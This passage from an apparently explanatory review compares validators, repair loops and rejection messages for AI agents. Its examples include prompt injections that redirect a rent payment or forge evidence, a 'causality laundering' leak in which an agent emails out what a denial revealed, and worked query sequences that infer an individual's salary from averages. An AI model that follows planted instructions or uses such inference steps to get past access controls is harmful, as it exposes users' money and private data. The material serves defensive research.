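| No authority | Changing an order without the customer's confirmation | 572 | Pass if the customer confirms, but not if the order belongs to someone else |
| Prohibited by the policy | Cancelling a non-refundable ticket | 313 | Pass only as a different action |

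Most of these categories include both fixable and unfixable cases, so the category alone is not enough to decide whether a loop should continue. Sankar and colleagues therefore also sorted the 1,613 policy denials by what it would take to fix each one.

| What the fix requires | Denials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Different argument values | 252 | 16% |
| A tool that the assistant has | 534 | 33% |
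| An earlier step, such as verifying the customer's identity | 298 | 18% |
| The customer's approval | 185 | 11% |
| No fix, because the action has already been done | 191 | 12% |
| No fix, because the policy does not allow the action | 153 | 9% |

The usual instruction to fix the errors and try again suits the 252 denials caused by argument values, since editing the call can solve those. For 344 denials, about a fifth, there was nothing to fix, so stopping, as the simple rule requires, would have been right. The 534 denials in the second row are close to ordinary errors. Of the remaining 1,079, 735, or about two thirds, had a possible remedy that the simple rule would have ruled out. That share would probably be lower among users deliberately seeking something forbidden, because τ²-bench tests customer service rather than attacks.

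LeanGuard can also search for a corrected version of a denied call without the model. It tries up to 32 changes to the call's arguments, such as another payment method or another bill, and returns the first version it can prove the policy allows. The search found one for 88 of the 252 argument denials, typically in 2 milliseconds. In 64 cases the new version sent a refund to the original payment method, and in 18 it paid for a flight change by card instead of with a travel certificate. All of these had been in the category "prohibited by the policy", which sounds like the least repairable of the five categories.

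The search ran on recordings of the conversations, so no assistant received its suggestions. In 22 of the 88 cases, the assistant later made the same corrected call by itself, and 16 of those 22 tasks succeeded, compared with only 7 of the other 66. A proof that the policy allows a refund to the old card doesn't show that the customer wants the refund there.

Only the customer can supply a missing approval, so the loop has to stop generating and ask for it. The gate in *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) goes further by using up the customer's confirmation on each attempt to change data, even if the attempt fails. A retry therefore needs fresh approval, whatever caused the failure. Yu and colleagues argue that an assistant retrying alone could drift far from what the customer agreed to. An ordinary error can become a security matter when the output carries out something a person has approved.

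The rule itself may also be wrong. When Yu and colleagues had a model turn written policies into rules, one rule blocked every tool, including the two used to verify a customer's identity, until the assistant had completed that verification. Another forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the company should send them. This second rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in conversations that had otherwise succeeded. A model that gets past such a rule has learned nothing about the policy, and no number of retries can properly fix the rejection, so the developer has to correct the rule.

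### Bare and explained denials

In Sankar and colleagues' experiment, explaining denials reduced the number of blocked calls from 983 to 719. The models repeated the same call and were denied again 30% of the time after a bare denial and 22% of the time after an explained one. Recovered actions, which are denied actions that later ran once the model had met the missing requirement, rose from 34 to 48, or from 5.5% to 9.1% of all denied actions. At least for these fairly small models, remedies were often available in principle but rarely led to a recovered action.

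No call that the formal policy forbids ran under either kind of denial, while at least 33 ran without the guard. By design, LeanGuard lets a call run only if it passes the check, so neither extra tries nor informative messages can get a call that breaks its rules to run. *MetaPermit* (2026), which tested a similar gate on 70 cases that included an attack, also reports that explanations improved recovery without weakening security.

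The table gives the share of tasks that each model completed in the LeanGuard experiment.

| Model | No guard | Bare denials | Explained denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 48.9% | 41.4% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 68.3% | 66.9% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 83.8% | 79.5% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 84.9% | 80.9% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 77.7% | 75.9% | 71.2% |
| All models | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |

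Denials without an explanation lowered task success by 3.8 points, more than chance would explain. Explained denials lowered it by 1.8 points, but that drop could be due to chance, as could the 2-point difference between the two kinds of denial. With explanations, success fell overall only on the shop tasks, possibly in part because one shop rule, which allowed a single change per order, was stricter than the written policy.

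Qwen3.8-27B, the largest model, did worse when denials came with explanations, but the explanations probably weren't the cause. It solved 43 tasks in the run without explanations that it failed in the run with them. In 35 of those, the run with explanations had no denials, so the model never saw an explanation. Each task ran once per condition with a simulated customer whose replies vary, so the conversations could diverge before any denial. The model also recovered 10 denied actions with explanations and only 3 without.

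### What the formal rules leave out

LeanGuard enforces the rules its developers wrote in Lean, which cover only part of the benchmark's written policy. To look for other violations, Sankar and colleagues had a language model judge each conversation against the full policy. The model flagged 9.7% of conversations without the guard, 5.6% when the guard denied calls without explanation, and 6.5% when it explained its denials. In the flagged conversations with the guard, LeanGuard had approved every call.

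Some of the flags were the judge's mistakes. For example, it failed to account for records showing that the phone was abroad, and so objected to 18 cases in which the assistant switched on roaming. Other flags pointed to requirements missing from the formal rules, such as a limit on a customer's total data top-ups and a ban on handing customers to a human agent too early. A few came from faulty confirmations by a second model, which stood in for the customer's confirmation screen. One approval it recorded left out the customer's payment limit.

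A forbidden action can pass through these gaps, so the earlier worry about repeated, informed tries applies again. The rate is slightly higher with explanations, as it would be if they steered models towards violations that the formal rules miss, but the difference is small enough to be chance.

A second benchmark, DTap, contains deliberate attacks. With LeanGuard and explained denials, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%. The rate for attacks that planted instructions in tool outputs and other outside content fell from 22.3% to 3.8%. The DTap tests did not include denials without explanations, so these figures do not separate the effect of the explanations from that of the guard itself.

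They also came with a large drop in success on legitimate tasks, from 53.1% to 12.5%, because in this test the assistant could read the customer's records but had no permission to change anything and no way to get approval. For the phone company, whose legitimate tasks rarely require changes, that success rate stayed at 75%, while direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. The rule of never retrying would cause a similar drop wherever legitimate work depends on an approval that the assistant has not yet asked for.

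In all 289 attacks that still succeeded, LeanGuard let through no tool call that changed anything, and in 158 of them it let through no call at all. The harm was in the text of the reply, such as a false statement about company policy, a request for passport details under a pretext or a manipulated diagnosis. Among customer-service and travel attacks that depended only on the reply, 41.0% succeeded without the guard and 30.2% with it. In the scarf example, a guard on tool calls could keep the address out of the delivery record and the notes, but if the assistant had already looked the address up, it could still include it in its reply to the guest.

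## What happens when a model rewrites a database query that broke an access rule?

Many organisations let people question a database in plain English, using a language model to translate each question into SQL, the standard language for database queries. A program can then check exactly which data the query uses. *Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL* (Miyamoto, Xin and Yamana, 2026) tested a repair loop in this setting, with an explicit access policy and one to ten retries. The loop removed nearly all the violations in most tests, but with smaller models it did so mainly by producing refusals and broken queries.

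### Four permissions for a column

Suppose a hotel's access policy lets managers see the average salary of its receptionists but not individual salaries. A query that begins `SELECT AVG(salary)` follows the policy, while one that begins `SELECT salary` breaks it. Both use the salary column, so a rule that allows or bans the whole column would either expose individual salaries or block the average.

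Miyamoto and colleagues therefore gave each column one of four permissions, which depend on how a query uses it.

| Permission | Where the column may appear | What a manager could get if salary had this permission |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anywhere | A list of every salary |
| Condition only | In filters, and in conditions that link two tables | The names of staff who earn over 60,000 |
| Aggregate only | Inside a count, a sum or an average | The average salary |
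| Hidden | Nowhere | Nothing based on salary |

The aggregate-only permission does not cover the highest or lowest value, either of which would be one person's salary.

### The questions and the retry message

The test questions came from Spider and BIRD, two public collections that pair questions about databases with reference queries. Miyamoto and colleagues added permissions to both and called the results Spider-CU (1,034 questions) and BIRD-CU (1,534). A program assigned the permissions based on column names and how existing queries used each column. It hid columns such as email addresses, phone numbers and ages, and made columns that link tables condition-only. The reference query breaks these permissions for 34% of the Spider-CU questions and 46% of the BIRD-CU ones.

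Cases like the salary example are rare. Only 23 of the 451 violations in Spider-CU's reference queries involve an aggregate-only column, and BIRD-CU has none. Most violations involve condition-only columns, and some of these are easy to repair. For example, if singer_id links two tables, COUNT(singer_id) breaks the policy, but the policy always allows COUNT(*), which normally gives the same number.

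The initial prompt included every column's permission and an instruction to answer REFUSE if no permitted query could answer the question. When a query broke the policy, the rejection message repeated the query and listed each offending column, its permission and how the query had misused it. For the salary list, those details would be that salary is aggregate-only and that the query used it as an output. The message ended with the rules and a request for a compliant query or a refusal. The default messages in the libraries described earlier contain only a request for a corrected output, so they put more pressure on the model to produce an output instead of refusing.

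### Retries reduced the violations

The table shows the percentage of all questions that ended in a query that broke the policy.

| Model and benchmark | No retry | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B, Spider-CU | 30.66 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B, Spider-CU | 42.36 | 5.51 | 4.55 | 0.48 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, Spider-CU | 4.84 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
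| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B, BIRD-CU | 15.12 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B, BIRD-CU | 39.50 | 8.74 | 4.95 | 1.63 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, BIRD-CU | 0.98 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

Miyamoto and colleagues also tested two Claude models, with either no retries or up to three. With up to three retries, Claude Opus 4.5's violation rate fell from 20.41% to 0.48% on Spider-CU and from 17.80% to 5.02% on BIRD-CU.

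For these questions, the repair loop made violations much rarer, and allowing more retries never made them more common. But nobody in the experiment was trying to get around the policy. The questions were ordinary, and no user reworded them or argued after a refusal.

The fall in violations does not mean that the models found permitted ways to answer. Comparing the totals for Spider-CU with and without retries gives the following counts:

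| Outcome after up to three retries | Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Violations on the first try | 317 | 211 |
| Still a violation | 4 | 5 |
| Became a permitted query | 1 | 105 |
| Became a refusal | 221 | 100 |
| Became a failed query | 91 | 1 |

A query counts as failed if the database cannot read or run it, or if the model's reply is empty. With three retries, Qwen 7B's failure rate on Spider-CU rose from 1.26% to 10.06%, and DeepSeek's rose from 6.58% to 34.04%. The retries prevented leaks but gave Qwen 7B users only one more usable query in over a thousand questions. Opus turned about half of its violations into permitted queries, so whether a retry is useful depends heavily on the model.

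### Why some violations remained

The program that triggers the retries and the measure of violations are meant to apply the same policy. Any violations left at the end may seem odd if the program sends back every violating query.

The most likely explanation is that the program returned the last query when the retries ran out, even though the validator had just rejected it. Miyamoto and colleagues do not say what happens then, so this is an inference from their token counts. With Qwen 7B on Spider-CU, four violations remained whether the limit was three retries or ten. But average tokens per question rose from 740 to 784 with the higher limit, so the validator was still rejecting some queries. If those were the same four, the validator caught them every time, and the leak came from releasing a rejected query. In that case, a loop that fails closed, returning no query when the retries run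 out, would have prevented it.

The two checks may also differ slightly in practice. Miyamoto and colleagues tested another method, based on a system called IterGen, which checks each column name once the model has written it and backs up if the name breaks the policy. A final check is supposed to turn any remaining violation into a refusal, yet 1.35% to 2.51% of the method's Spider-CU outputs were still scored as violations. In this test, at least, the final check must have missed some violations that the scoring included.

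Opus had the highest violation rate of any model on BIRD-CU after three retries, with 77 of its original 273 violations remaining. This may be because it kept trying to answer questions that a smaller model would have refused. By the end, it refused about 26% of the questions, compared with 61% for Qwen 7B. More retries might have helped, but the tests with five and ten retries did not include the Claude models. All the models ran at a temperature of zero, which makes a model more likely to repeat a rejected query. A loop that samples more randomly might level off at a different point.

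The experiment reveals little about false acceptances because the validator and the measure apply the same policy. Suppose names are public and salaries are aggregate-only. A query for the average salary of employees named Ana Ruiz follows all four rules, but if there is only one Ana Ruiz, it returns her salary. The validator would accept this query, and the measure would count it as safe. The results show that models usually stop breaking the rules as written when told about the violation, but not how often they find a query that follows the rules and still reveals what the rules were meant to protect.

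The validator in this loop was a program, and replacing it with a model gave much worse results. In *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) had one model write a query and a second check it against the user's permissions. If the check failed, the system refused the request instead of retrying. In their tests, this worked better than asking one model to do both jobs. On Spider, it raised Mistral-7B's score for refusing the right requests from 0.60 to 0.87 out of 1. But longer policies were harder to enforce. With GPT-4o-mini in both roles on BIRD, the score was 0.90 for short policies and 0.69 for long ones.

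When Miyamoto and colleagues used Qwen 7B to both write and check queries on Spider-CU, 12.96% of questions still ended in a violation. The share that ended in a permitted, working query fell from 50% to 28%, so the checker was also rejecting many good queries. They suggest that a model tends to miss its own violations when it checks its work.

### Blocking forbidden columns during generation

Miyamoto and colleagues' own system, PCC-SQL, uses constrained decoding to prevent the model from writing a violating query. A language model writes one token at a time, scoring every possible next token before choosing one. Before each choice, PCC-SQL uses the query so far to determine how the next column name would be used. A name directly after SELECT is an output, a name after WHERE is a filter, and a name inside AVG( ) is the input to an average. PCC-SQL looks up which columns the policy allows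 in that position and sets the scores of all the others to minus infinity, so the model cannot choose them.

In the salary example, the model cannot write "salary" directly after SELECT, but it can write "AVG(" and then "salary". This blocks the column where it would expose individuals, while still letting the model write the authorised query for the average.

Column names often take several tokens, and a permitted name may begin with the same token as a forbidden one. PCC-SQL stores all the names as a tree of tokens and allows only branches that can still end in a permitted name. If the policy allows no column at the current position, PCC-SQL discards the partial query and refuses. It also refuses if the query uses unsupported SQL or fails a final check.

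PCC-SQL produced no violations with any of the three open models on Spider-CU, BIRD-CU or a third benchmark adapted from Klisura and colleagues' data. It needs one pass and used at most 10% more tokens than a single unprotected try. The next table compares it with the repair loop at three retries. "Usable" is the percentage of all questions for which the final query was permitted and ran. "Correct" covers only questions whose reference query was permitted, and is the percentage for which the model's query returned the same result.

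| Model and benchmark | Usable, repair loop | Usable, PCC-SQL | Correct, repair loop | Correct, PCC-SQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, Spider-CU | 50.2 | 88.7 | 59.1 | 47.2 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B, Spider-CU | 54.4 | 64.8 | 52.9 | 35.5 |
| Qwen 32B, Spider-CU | 25.0 | 80.6 | 32.9 | 48.2 |
| Qwen 7B, BIRD-CU | 31.9 | 78.0 | 17.7 | 11.4 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B, BIRD-CU | 45.0 | 49.0 | 18.0 | 11.9 |
| Qwen 32B, BIRD-CU | 5.3 | 76.6 | 4.3 | 18.2 |

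PCC-SQL always returned more usable queries than the repair loop, but with the two smaller models it gave fewer correct answers. On the 684 Spider-CU questions with a permitted reference query, Qwen 7B returned 609 usable queries with PCC-SQL, of which 323 were correct. With the repair loop it returned 508, of which 404 were correct. PCC-SQL gave 286 wrong answers that looked like normal results, compared with 104 from the loop. A likely cause is that a model blocked from using one column uses another, so the query runs but answers a different question.

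Qwen 32B improved on both measures because it had originally refused far too many questions. Without PCC-SQL or retries, it refused 69% of the Spider-CU questions, about twice the share of questions whose reference query broke the policy. With PCC-SQL, it refused about 17%.

Miyamoto and colleagues also report that Qwen 7B with PCC-SQL returned a permitted query for 88% of the Spider-CU questions whose reference query was forbidden. This figure counts any permitted query that runs. They did not test whether those queries served the request, so some may not be real alternatives.

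PCC-SQL does not support queries that combine two result sets (such as UNION), named intermediate results, CASE expressions, or window functions, which calculate values such as rankings and running totals. About 92% of the reference queries in each benchmark use none of these features. PCC-SQL also needs access to the model's token scores, so Miyamoto and colleagues could not use it with the Claude models, which they accessed through an online service. A repair loop needs only the finished text, so it works with any model.

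### What a check on each query cannot see

Suppose the hotel has ten receptionists, and a manager asks for their average salary. The answer is 50,000, so together they earn 500,000. The manager then asks for the average without Ana. The answer is 48,000, so the other nine earn 432,000, and Ana earns the difference, 68,000.

Both queries use the salary column only inside an average. A validator that checks each query separately accepts both on the first try, so a repair loop never starts. PCC-SQL would also allow both. If the manager had first asked for Ana's salary directly, the loop might have made things worse, because the rejection message would have included the rule that salaries may appear in averages, and each average is a legitimate alternative on its own.

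One remedy is to refuse averages over very small groups. Snowflake's *Aggregation policies*, part of a commercial database's documentation, describes such a rule, which requires each group in the results to contain a minimum number of rows. This stops a manager from getting the "average" salary of one person, but it doesn't prevent the subtraction, because the groups of ten and nine can both meet the minimum. Snowflake warns that someone who makes enough queries could still work out an individual value, and recommends the feature for partners whom the data's owner already trusts.

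*The Tracker*, a 1979 paper by Denning, Denning and Schwartz, showed how general this problem is. It uses an invented university college with 12 employees, whose database answers a query only if it covers at least two people and leaves out at least two. Dodd is the only woman who is a computer science professor, so nobody can ask for her salary directly. But the database will give the total salary of the five women, $90,000, and of the four women who are not computer science professors, $75,000. The difference, $15,000, is Dodd's salary.

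They then showed that a single well-chosen group can expose anyone in the database. In their example, the group is the seven men. The steps are:

1. Add the men's total to the women's total, which gives $194,000 for the whole college.
2. Ask for the total for everyone who is either a man or a female computer science professor. This is the men plus Dodd, and comes to $119,000.
3. Ask for the total for everyone who is either a woman or a female computer science professor. Dodd is already one of the women, so this is $90,000.
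4. Add the last two totals and subtract the first. Dodd appears twice in the sum and everyone else once, so what remains is her salary: 119,000 + 90,000 − 194,000 = $15,000.

To find another person's salary, the questioner only needs to replace Dodd's description with that person's. In a database of n people with a minimum group size of k, the method works with any group of 2k to n − 2k people. Denning and colleagues found that almost all databases contain such a group and that it is usually easy to find. Raising the minimum far enough to prevent this would make the database useless for statistics.

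Filters can reveal values too. If salary is condition-only, a manager can ask whether Ana is among the staff who earn over 50,000, then over 75,000, narrowing the range with each answer. As in the earlier number-guessing example, about 20 answers can identify one value among a million. Snowflake's *Projection policies* describes a similar permission to match on a column without displaying it, and warns that a user can still filter for a particular person. A user can also join the protected column to an unprotected table and read any matching values there.

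To catch these combinations, a validator has to consider the user's earlier queries as well as the current one. In *SAFENLIDB*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could do this, using 540 conversations that include attacks built from harmless-looking queries. The model has to decide whether answering the latest question would reveal protected data. GPT-4o, now an old model, recognised half of the attacks based on totals and averages, and Llama 3 70B recognised 7%. A much smaller Llama model that they trained for this task recognised 80% but also misjudged about 16% of the safe conversations.

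Even with a perfect record of past queries, a validator can reveal an answer by refusing to give it. Suppose a user knows that three people earn 150,000 in total and asks for the highest of their salaries. If the highest is 50,000, all three must earn exactly that, so the validator refuses. If it refuses only when an answer would expose someone, the user can infer all three salaries from the refusal. To avoid this, the validator must base its decision only on what the user already knows.

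Another approach is to make the answers slightly inexact. Snowflake offers differential privacy, which adds random noise to totals and averages, with more noise for queries that come close to singling someone out. It also estimates how much each query could reveal and counts that amount against a privacy budget for the user or group. Unlike a repair loop's attempt budget, which limits the tries within one run, this budget covers all of a user's queries, including those that a validator would accept on the first try. In the receptionist example, an error of 1,000 in the ten-person average would change the manager's estimate of Ana's salary by 10,000. The drawback is that honest users also get inexact averages and lose access once they have used up the budget.

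## How much should a rejection message reveal?

The rejection messages in the database tests were detailed, but nobody was trying to misuse them. An attacker who can read such a message may learn what to try next. This problem is older than language models. *Know Why Your Access Was Denied* (Kapadia and Sampemane, 2004) examines how a system can give people useful feedback on a refusal while controlling how much of its security policy it discloses.

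Revealing too little can also weaken security, because an administrator who cannot tell which permission is missing may grant far too many. Xu et al. (2017) studied how system administrators resolve "access denied" problems and found that many security misconfigurations came from trial and error, which they attribute largely to inadequate feedback.

### One blocked payment, three messages

*FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the trade-off with a rent payment. A user asks a banking assistant to read a notice from the landlord and adjust the rent. The notice raises the rent from €1,100 to €1,200, but an attacker has added a line giving a new account for future payments. The assistant proposes one update to the scheduled payment that contains both the right amount and the attacker's account, and the validator rejects it.

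| Message | Content | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | "This request can't be completed as-is." | The assistant gives up and the rent stays at the old amount. The attacker learns only that the validator rejected the call. |
| Stated rule | The new account appears only in the notice, and the recipient of a recurring payment must appear in at least two transaction records. | The assistant looks for a second record. The attacker forges one in the next tool result, and the payment goes to the attacker. |
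| Tied to the request | The last rent payment was transaction 7, for €1,100 to the usual account. The request covers its amount, not its recipient. | The assistant changes only the amount. |

The third message is as detailed as the second, but the attacker can meet the condition in the second by writing more text. The third refers to the user's own request, which the attacker cannot change.

Man and colleagues also ran a version of this scenario five times with each of two validators. The assistant never completed the rent change when the validator gave a fixed refusal, but completed it in four of the five runs with FORK, their own validator. They chose this case to show recovery, and their two published transcripts are not quite comparable. In the fixed-refusal transcript, the assistant had picked the right payment but added the attacker's account. In the FORK transcript, it had tried to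 change a Spotify subscription, and FORK's message identified the correct payment.

### How the FORK experiment works

FORK is a language model that checks every tool call and reply against written guidelines before they take effect. When it rejects one, it privately records the real reason for the rejection so the system's operator can read it, and writes a short public message that the assistant, the user and the attacker can all read.

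The attacker is another language model. It reads each public message and can then rewrite the user's next message or a tool's next result before the assistant sees it. In the verified-user scenarios, the validator also receives the user's original request by a route that the attacker cannot alter. In the hostile-user scenarios, the attacker is the user, so the validator has no trusted request.

The test set, FORK-World, contains 677 scenarios adapted from published security benchmarks, 474 with a verified user and 203 with a hostile one. Each scenario runs five times and counts as a success if any run succeeds. The attacker adapts within a run but keeps no memory between runs, so the results leave out anything a real attacker could learn from one conversation to the next.

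### Explanations helped the attacker more than the user

Man and colleagues first compared two versions of the validator that had no learned guidelines. One always gave the same refusal. The other explained each rejection, but its instructions required it to describe a problem that someone could check independently, without revealing how it had detected the problem or suggesting a fix that an attacker could satisfy just by claiming something. These limits should rule out a message like the one about two transaction records.

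The table gives the results for verified users, with Qwen3-Next-80B as the assistant and Qwen3-32B as the validator. The attack success rate is the share of attacks whose harmful goal takes effect.

| Validator | Attack success rate | Legitimate tasks completed under attack | Legitimate tasks completed with no attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 73.8% | 81.8% |
| Untrained, fixed refusals | 30.3% | 58.6% | 70.9% |
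| Untrained, explained refusals | 39.3% | 60.1% | 71.5% |
| Trained FORK | 31.1% | 68.4% | 77.9% |

Even with the written limits, the untrained explanations led to about 43 more successful attacks and only about 7 more completed tasks over 474 scenarios.

Training brought the attack success rate back down, close to the level with fixed refusals, while more legitimate tasks succeeded. It used 65 pairs of goals, one legitimate and one harmful in the same setting, so that the validator could not do well by blocking one kind of action. The attacker made five attempts at each harmful goal and, unlike in the final test, carried what it had learned from one attempt to the next. A program checked what had changed in the simulated environment. Language models then compared the attempts and added lessons to the attacker's list of tactics and the validator's list of guidelines, while the models' weights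 stayed the same.

One of the resulting guidelines covers confidential lists, such as a list of approved payment destinations. The message may say that the destination the user supplied is not on the list, but it must not name the entries, say how many there are, or indicate whether any other destination is on the list. A long series of refusals could reveal the list, although no single refusal would. Another guideline has the validator reject a forbidden outcome again if it is resubmitted in different words, in parts or through a different tool.

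The attacker's access to the messages during training mattered. When Man and colleagues showed the attacker a fixed string instead of each message, the attack success rate against the finished validator was 39.5%, about the same as against the untrained version that gave explanations.

### Separating better messages from better decisions

Training changed both what FORK blocked and the messages it wrote, so the drop from 39.3% to 31.1% may not be due to the messages. A second comparison, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the validator, separates the two effects.

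| Measure | Untrained decisions, fixed refusals | Trained decisions, fixed refusals | Trained decisions, trained messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 22.8% | 22.6% | 22.1% |
| Legitimate tasks completed under attack | 64.0% | 60.1% | 86.1% |
| Runs with a rejection in which the legitimate task still succeeded | 38.5% | 58.1% | 79.2% |

With the same decision guidelines, the trained messages raised the share of completed tasks by 26 percentage points without increasing the attack success rate. This is strong evidence that an informative message does not have to help an attacker, at least when the validator has a trusted copy of the user's request. But Man and colleagues did not test untrained explanations with Sonnet 4.5, so a more capable validator might have written safe messages without training. They also trained each version only once, so small differences between versions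 could be due to chance.

FORK running on Sonnet 4.5 lowered the average attack success rate across three assistants from 78.4% to 14.1%. The share of legitimate tasks completed under attack rose slightly, from 84.6% to 86.3%. TS-Guard, the best of the other validators, gives the assistant its analysis of each rejected call. It left the attack success rate at 55.0%.

### Fixed attacks make explanations look safer

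In AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, the attacker's planted text stays the same whatever the validator does. Without a validator, attacks succeeded only 0.1% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.2% against GPT-5.6 Sol. On FORK-World, the rates were 66.3% and 73.9%.

Rejection messages cannot explain this gap, because there are none without a validator. The FORK-World attacker could adapt to the assistant's actions, but it could also rewrite the user's messages, and it had five runs instead of one. The extra runs explain little of the gap, since five independent tries at 0.1% each give only about 0.5%. The comparison does not show how much of the rest came from adapting and how much from rewriting the user's messages.

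Fixed attacks can also make a validator look much better than it is. With Qwen3-Next-80B as the assistant, TS-Guard held the attack success rate to 5.3% on AgentDojo but only to 54.6% on FORK-World. A developer who tested explained refusals only on AgentDojo would probably conclude that they added little risk, because they raised the rate there only from 1.2% to 2.7%. AgentDojo's attacker never reads the messages, so unless this rise was chance, it must have come through the assistant, which had both the planted text and the explanation in its context.

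### When the user is the attacker

When the requester is hostile, a validator has no trusted request to tie its message to. In these scenarios, between 54.9% and 76.6% of attacks succeeded without a validator, depending on the assistant. With FORK on Sonnet 4.5, between 23.5% and 34.6% succeeded. The average of 27.5% was almost twice the rate for verified users.

The hostile-user scenarios include no legitimate tasks, so a validator that refused everything would get a perfect score. Another benchmark, MT-AgentRisk, has a separate set of harmless tasks. FORK lowered the average attack success rate on that benchmark from 70.6% to 9.1%, although the attacks were fixed in advance. The assistants still completed 93.1% of the harmless tasks.

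Man and colleagues did not compare fixed and explained refusals for hostile users, although the choice may matter most there, since a hostile user reads each refusal directly. They caution that FORK's results for verified users depend on the platform protecting the original request, and that someone who designed attacks against the finished validator might find other weaknesses.

### A comparison in which explanations did no harm

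*MetaPermit* reports more favourable results. In its system, a language model answers five set questions about each proposed tool call, such as whether the user's request justifies the call's arguments. Fixed rules then allow or deny the call based on the answers. To test the refusal messages, the researchers ran 70 attack cases that had led to denials with three kinds of refusal. MiniMax-M2.7 served as the assistant and also answered the five questions.

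| Refusal | Legitimate tasks completed | Attack success rate | Denial cases in which the task still succeeded | Denial cases with a second denial | Average tool calls after the first denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation and guidance | 60.00% | 0.00% | 50.00% | 56.25% | 4.94 |
| Generic "Tool call denied" | 52.86% | 0.00% | 32.50% | 70.00% | 4.33 |
| Silence | 50.00% | 2.86% | 34.88% | 76.74% | 5.26 |

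Man and colleagues' "silent refusal" is closer to the generic refusal here, because their assistant at least learned that the validator had blocked the call.

The percentages correspond to 42, 37 and 35 completed tasks, so the differences could be due to chance. The attack success rate under silence comes from two cases, which may be scoring errors. In the system's main test with the same model, the automatic scorer counted six attacks as successful because the attacker's text appeared in the model's reasoning, although the model had rejected the instruction and made no harmful call.

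All 70 attacks used templates written beforehand, so the attacker could not adapt to a denial. The result suggests that explanations help an assistant return to the user's task, but it provides no evidence about an attacker who reads them. Even for fixed attacks, zero successes in 70 cases is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%.

### Does it matter whether an attacker can forge the evidence?

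The two results may be compatible if explanations do less harm when a rule depends on evidence that the attacker cannot produce. Anyone who can write into a tool's results can forge a second transaction record, but forging the user's original request is much harder if the system saved it before the attacker could alter it.

LeanGuard, which accepts nothing written in the conversation as evidence, fits this idea. Sankar and colleagues found that explaining its denials improved recovery without letting through any call that its formal rules forbid.

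A second experiment with *MetaPermit* gives more direct support. The researchers submitted 95 malicious calls, such as a transfer to the attacker's account, straight to the validator. The planted text included the full rule for allowing a call, more than a rejection message would normally reveal, and told the model to give the answers that would satisfy it. The validator allowed none of the calls. The planted text did change some answers, making 16.8% of the calls appear low-risk, but the model still judged in every case that the user's request did not justify the arguments.

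In one of the FORK transcripts, an attacker learned the reason for a refusal but could not use it to get past the validator. A user had asked for flight and car-rental information, and the attacker added a request for a calendar event. The validator rejected the addition because the original request covered only flights and car rental, and gave that reason in its message. The attacker then presented the event as a new request from the user, but the validator rejected it again because it had not arrived by the protected route.

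FORK also provides evidence against this explanation. Its untrained validator had the same protected request and instructions that only the user's request or the operator's settings could authorise an action, but explanations still raised the attack success rate by nine points. The attacker could not forge the request, but a language model had to determine whether it covered each action, and the attacker could influence the result. In the calendar scenario, a validator without the learned guidelines identified the event as unrequested but approved it as harmless. The event went into the calendar in two of five runs.

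A model's decision can also change when the attacker resubmits the same request. *MetaPermit* submitted 50 queries 20 times each, and only 42% received the same verdict every time. Some rejected calls might therefore pass on a later try, whatever the rejection message contained.

The evidence so far suggests, but does not establish, that explaining a rejection is safest when a program rather than a model compares the call with facts the attacker cannot write. Neither LeanGuard's nor *MetaPermit*'s comparison of refusals included an attacker who adapted to them, and FORK always used a model to decide. A proper test would vary the kind of evidence used to check the call while keeping the same adaptive attacker.

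### A next step instead of a reason

A message can help an agent recover without stating the rule. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026) tested how AI agents respond to different error messages from tools, with no attacker involved. When the agent had made an ordinary error, such as using the wrong format, its recovery rate with any of the more detailed messages was within four points of its rate with a generic notice.

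When a permission was missing, however, agents needed to know what to do next more than why the call had failed. Agents that received only the cause stopped without fixing the problem in at least 89% of trials. The recovery rate was 28% with the message "Please re-authorize to continue" and 53% when the message named the login tool.

In the scarf example, a message saying that the front desk handles lost property would point to the authorised alternative without mentioning the delivery field.

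The suggested step must also be one an attacker cannot fake. FORK's instructions forbid messages that ask someone to confirm or approve an action, because an attacker who can write in the conversation can claim to have done so. LeanGuard can safely suggest asking the customer to confirm, because its confirmations come through a separate screen.

### What a denial reveals without an explanation

Suppose a caller gives the hotel's assistant a name and asks for that person's room number. If the assistant replies "I can't share that guest's room number" for people who are staying at the hotel and "No such guest" for everyone else, the caller can find out whether that person is staying there without getting a room number.

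*Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes a similar leak involving an assistant that can read files and send email. Planted text instructs the assistant to open a protected Linux password file, and the policy blocks the call. If the error is "permission denied" rather than "file not found", the assistant can infer that the file exists. It then emails this fact to the attacker, as the planted text instructs. The email contains nothing from the file, so a security system that only tracks where data came from has no basis for blocking it.

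Chinaei uses the term "causality laundering" for an attack in which an assistant under an attacker's influence tries a forbidden action, learns something from the denial and passes it on through an action that appears harmless. One denial may reveal very little, but an attacker can combine the results of many attempts to map which files or accounts a system protects. The assistant could also use a calculator to turn the result into a number before sending it, which makes the connection to the denial harder to spot.

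Chinaei's proposed defence, the Agentic Reference Monitor, is a program that sits between the model and its tools. It keeps a graph of every tool call and the data that went into it, and tracks denials as follows:

1. When the program denies a call, it adds the denial to the graph.
2. It links that denial to the next call the model makes.
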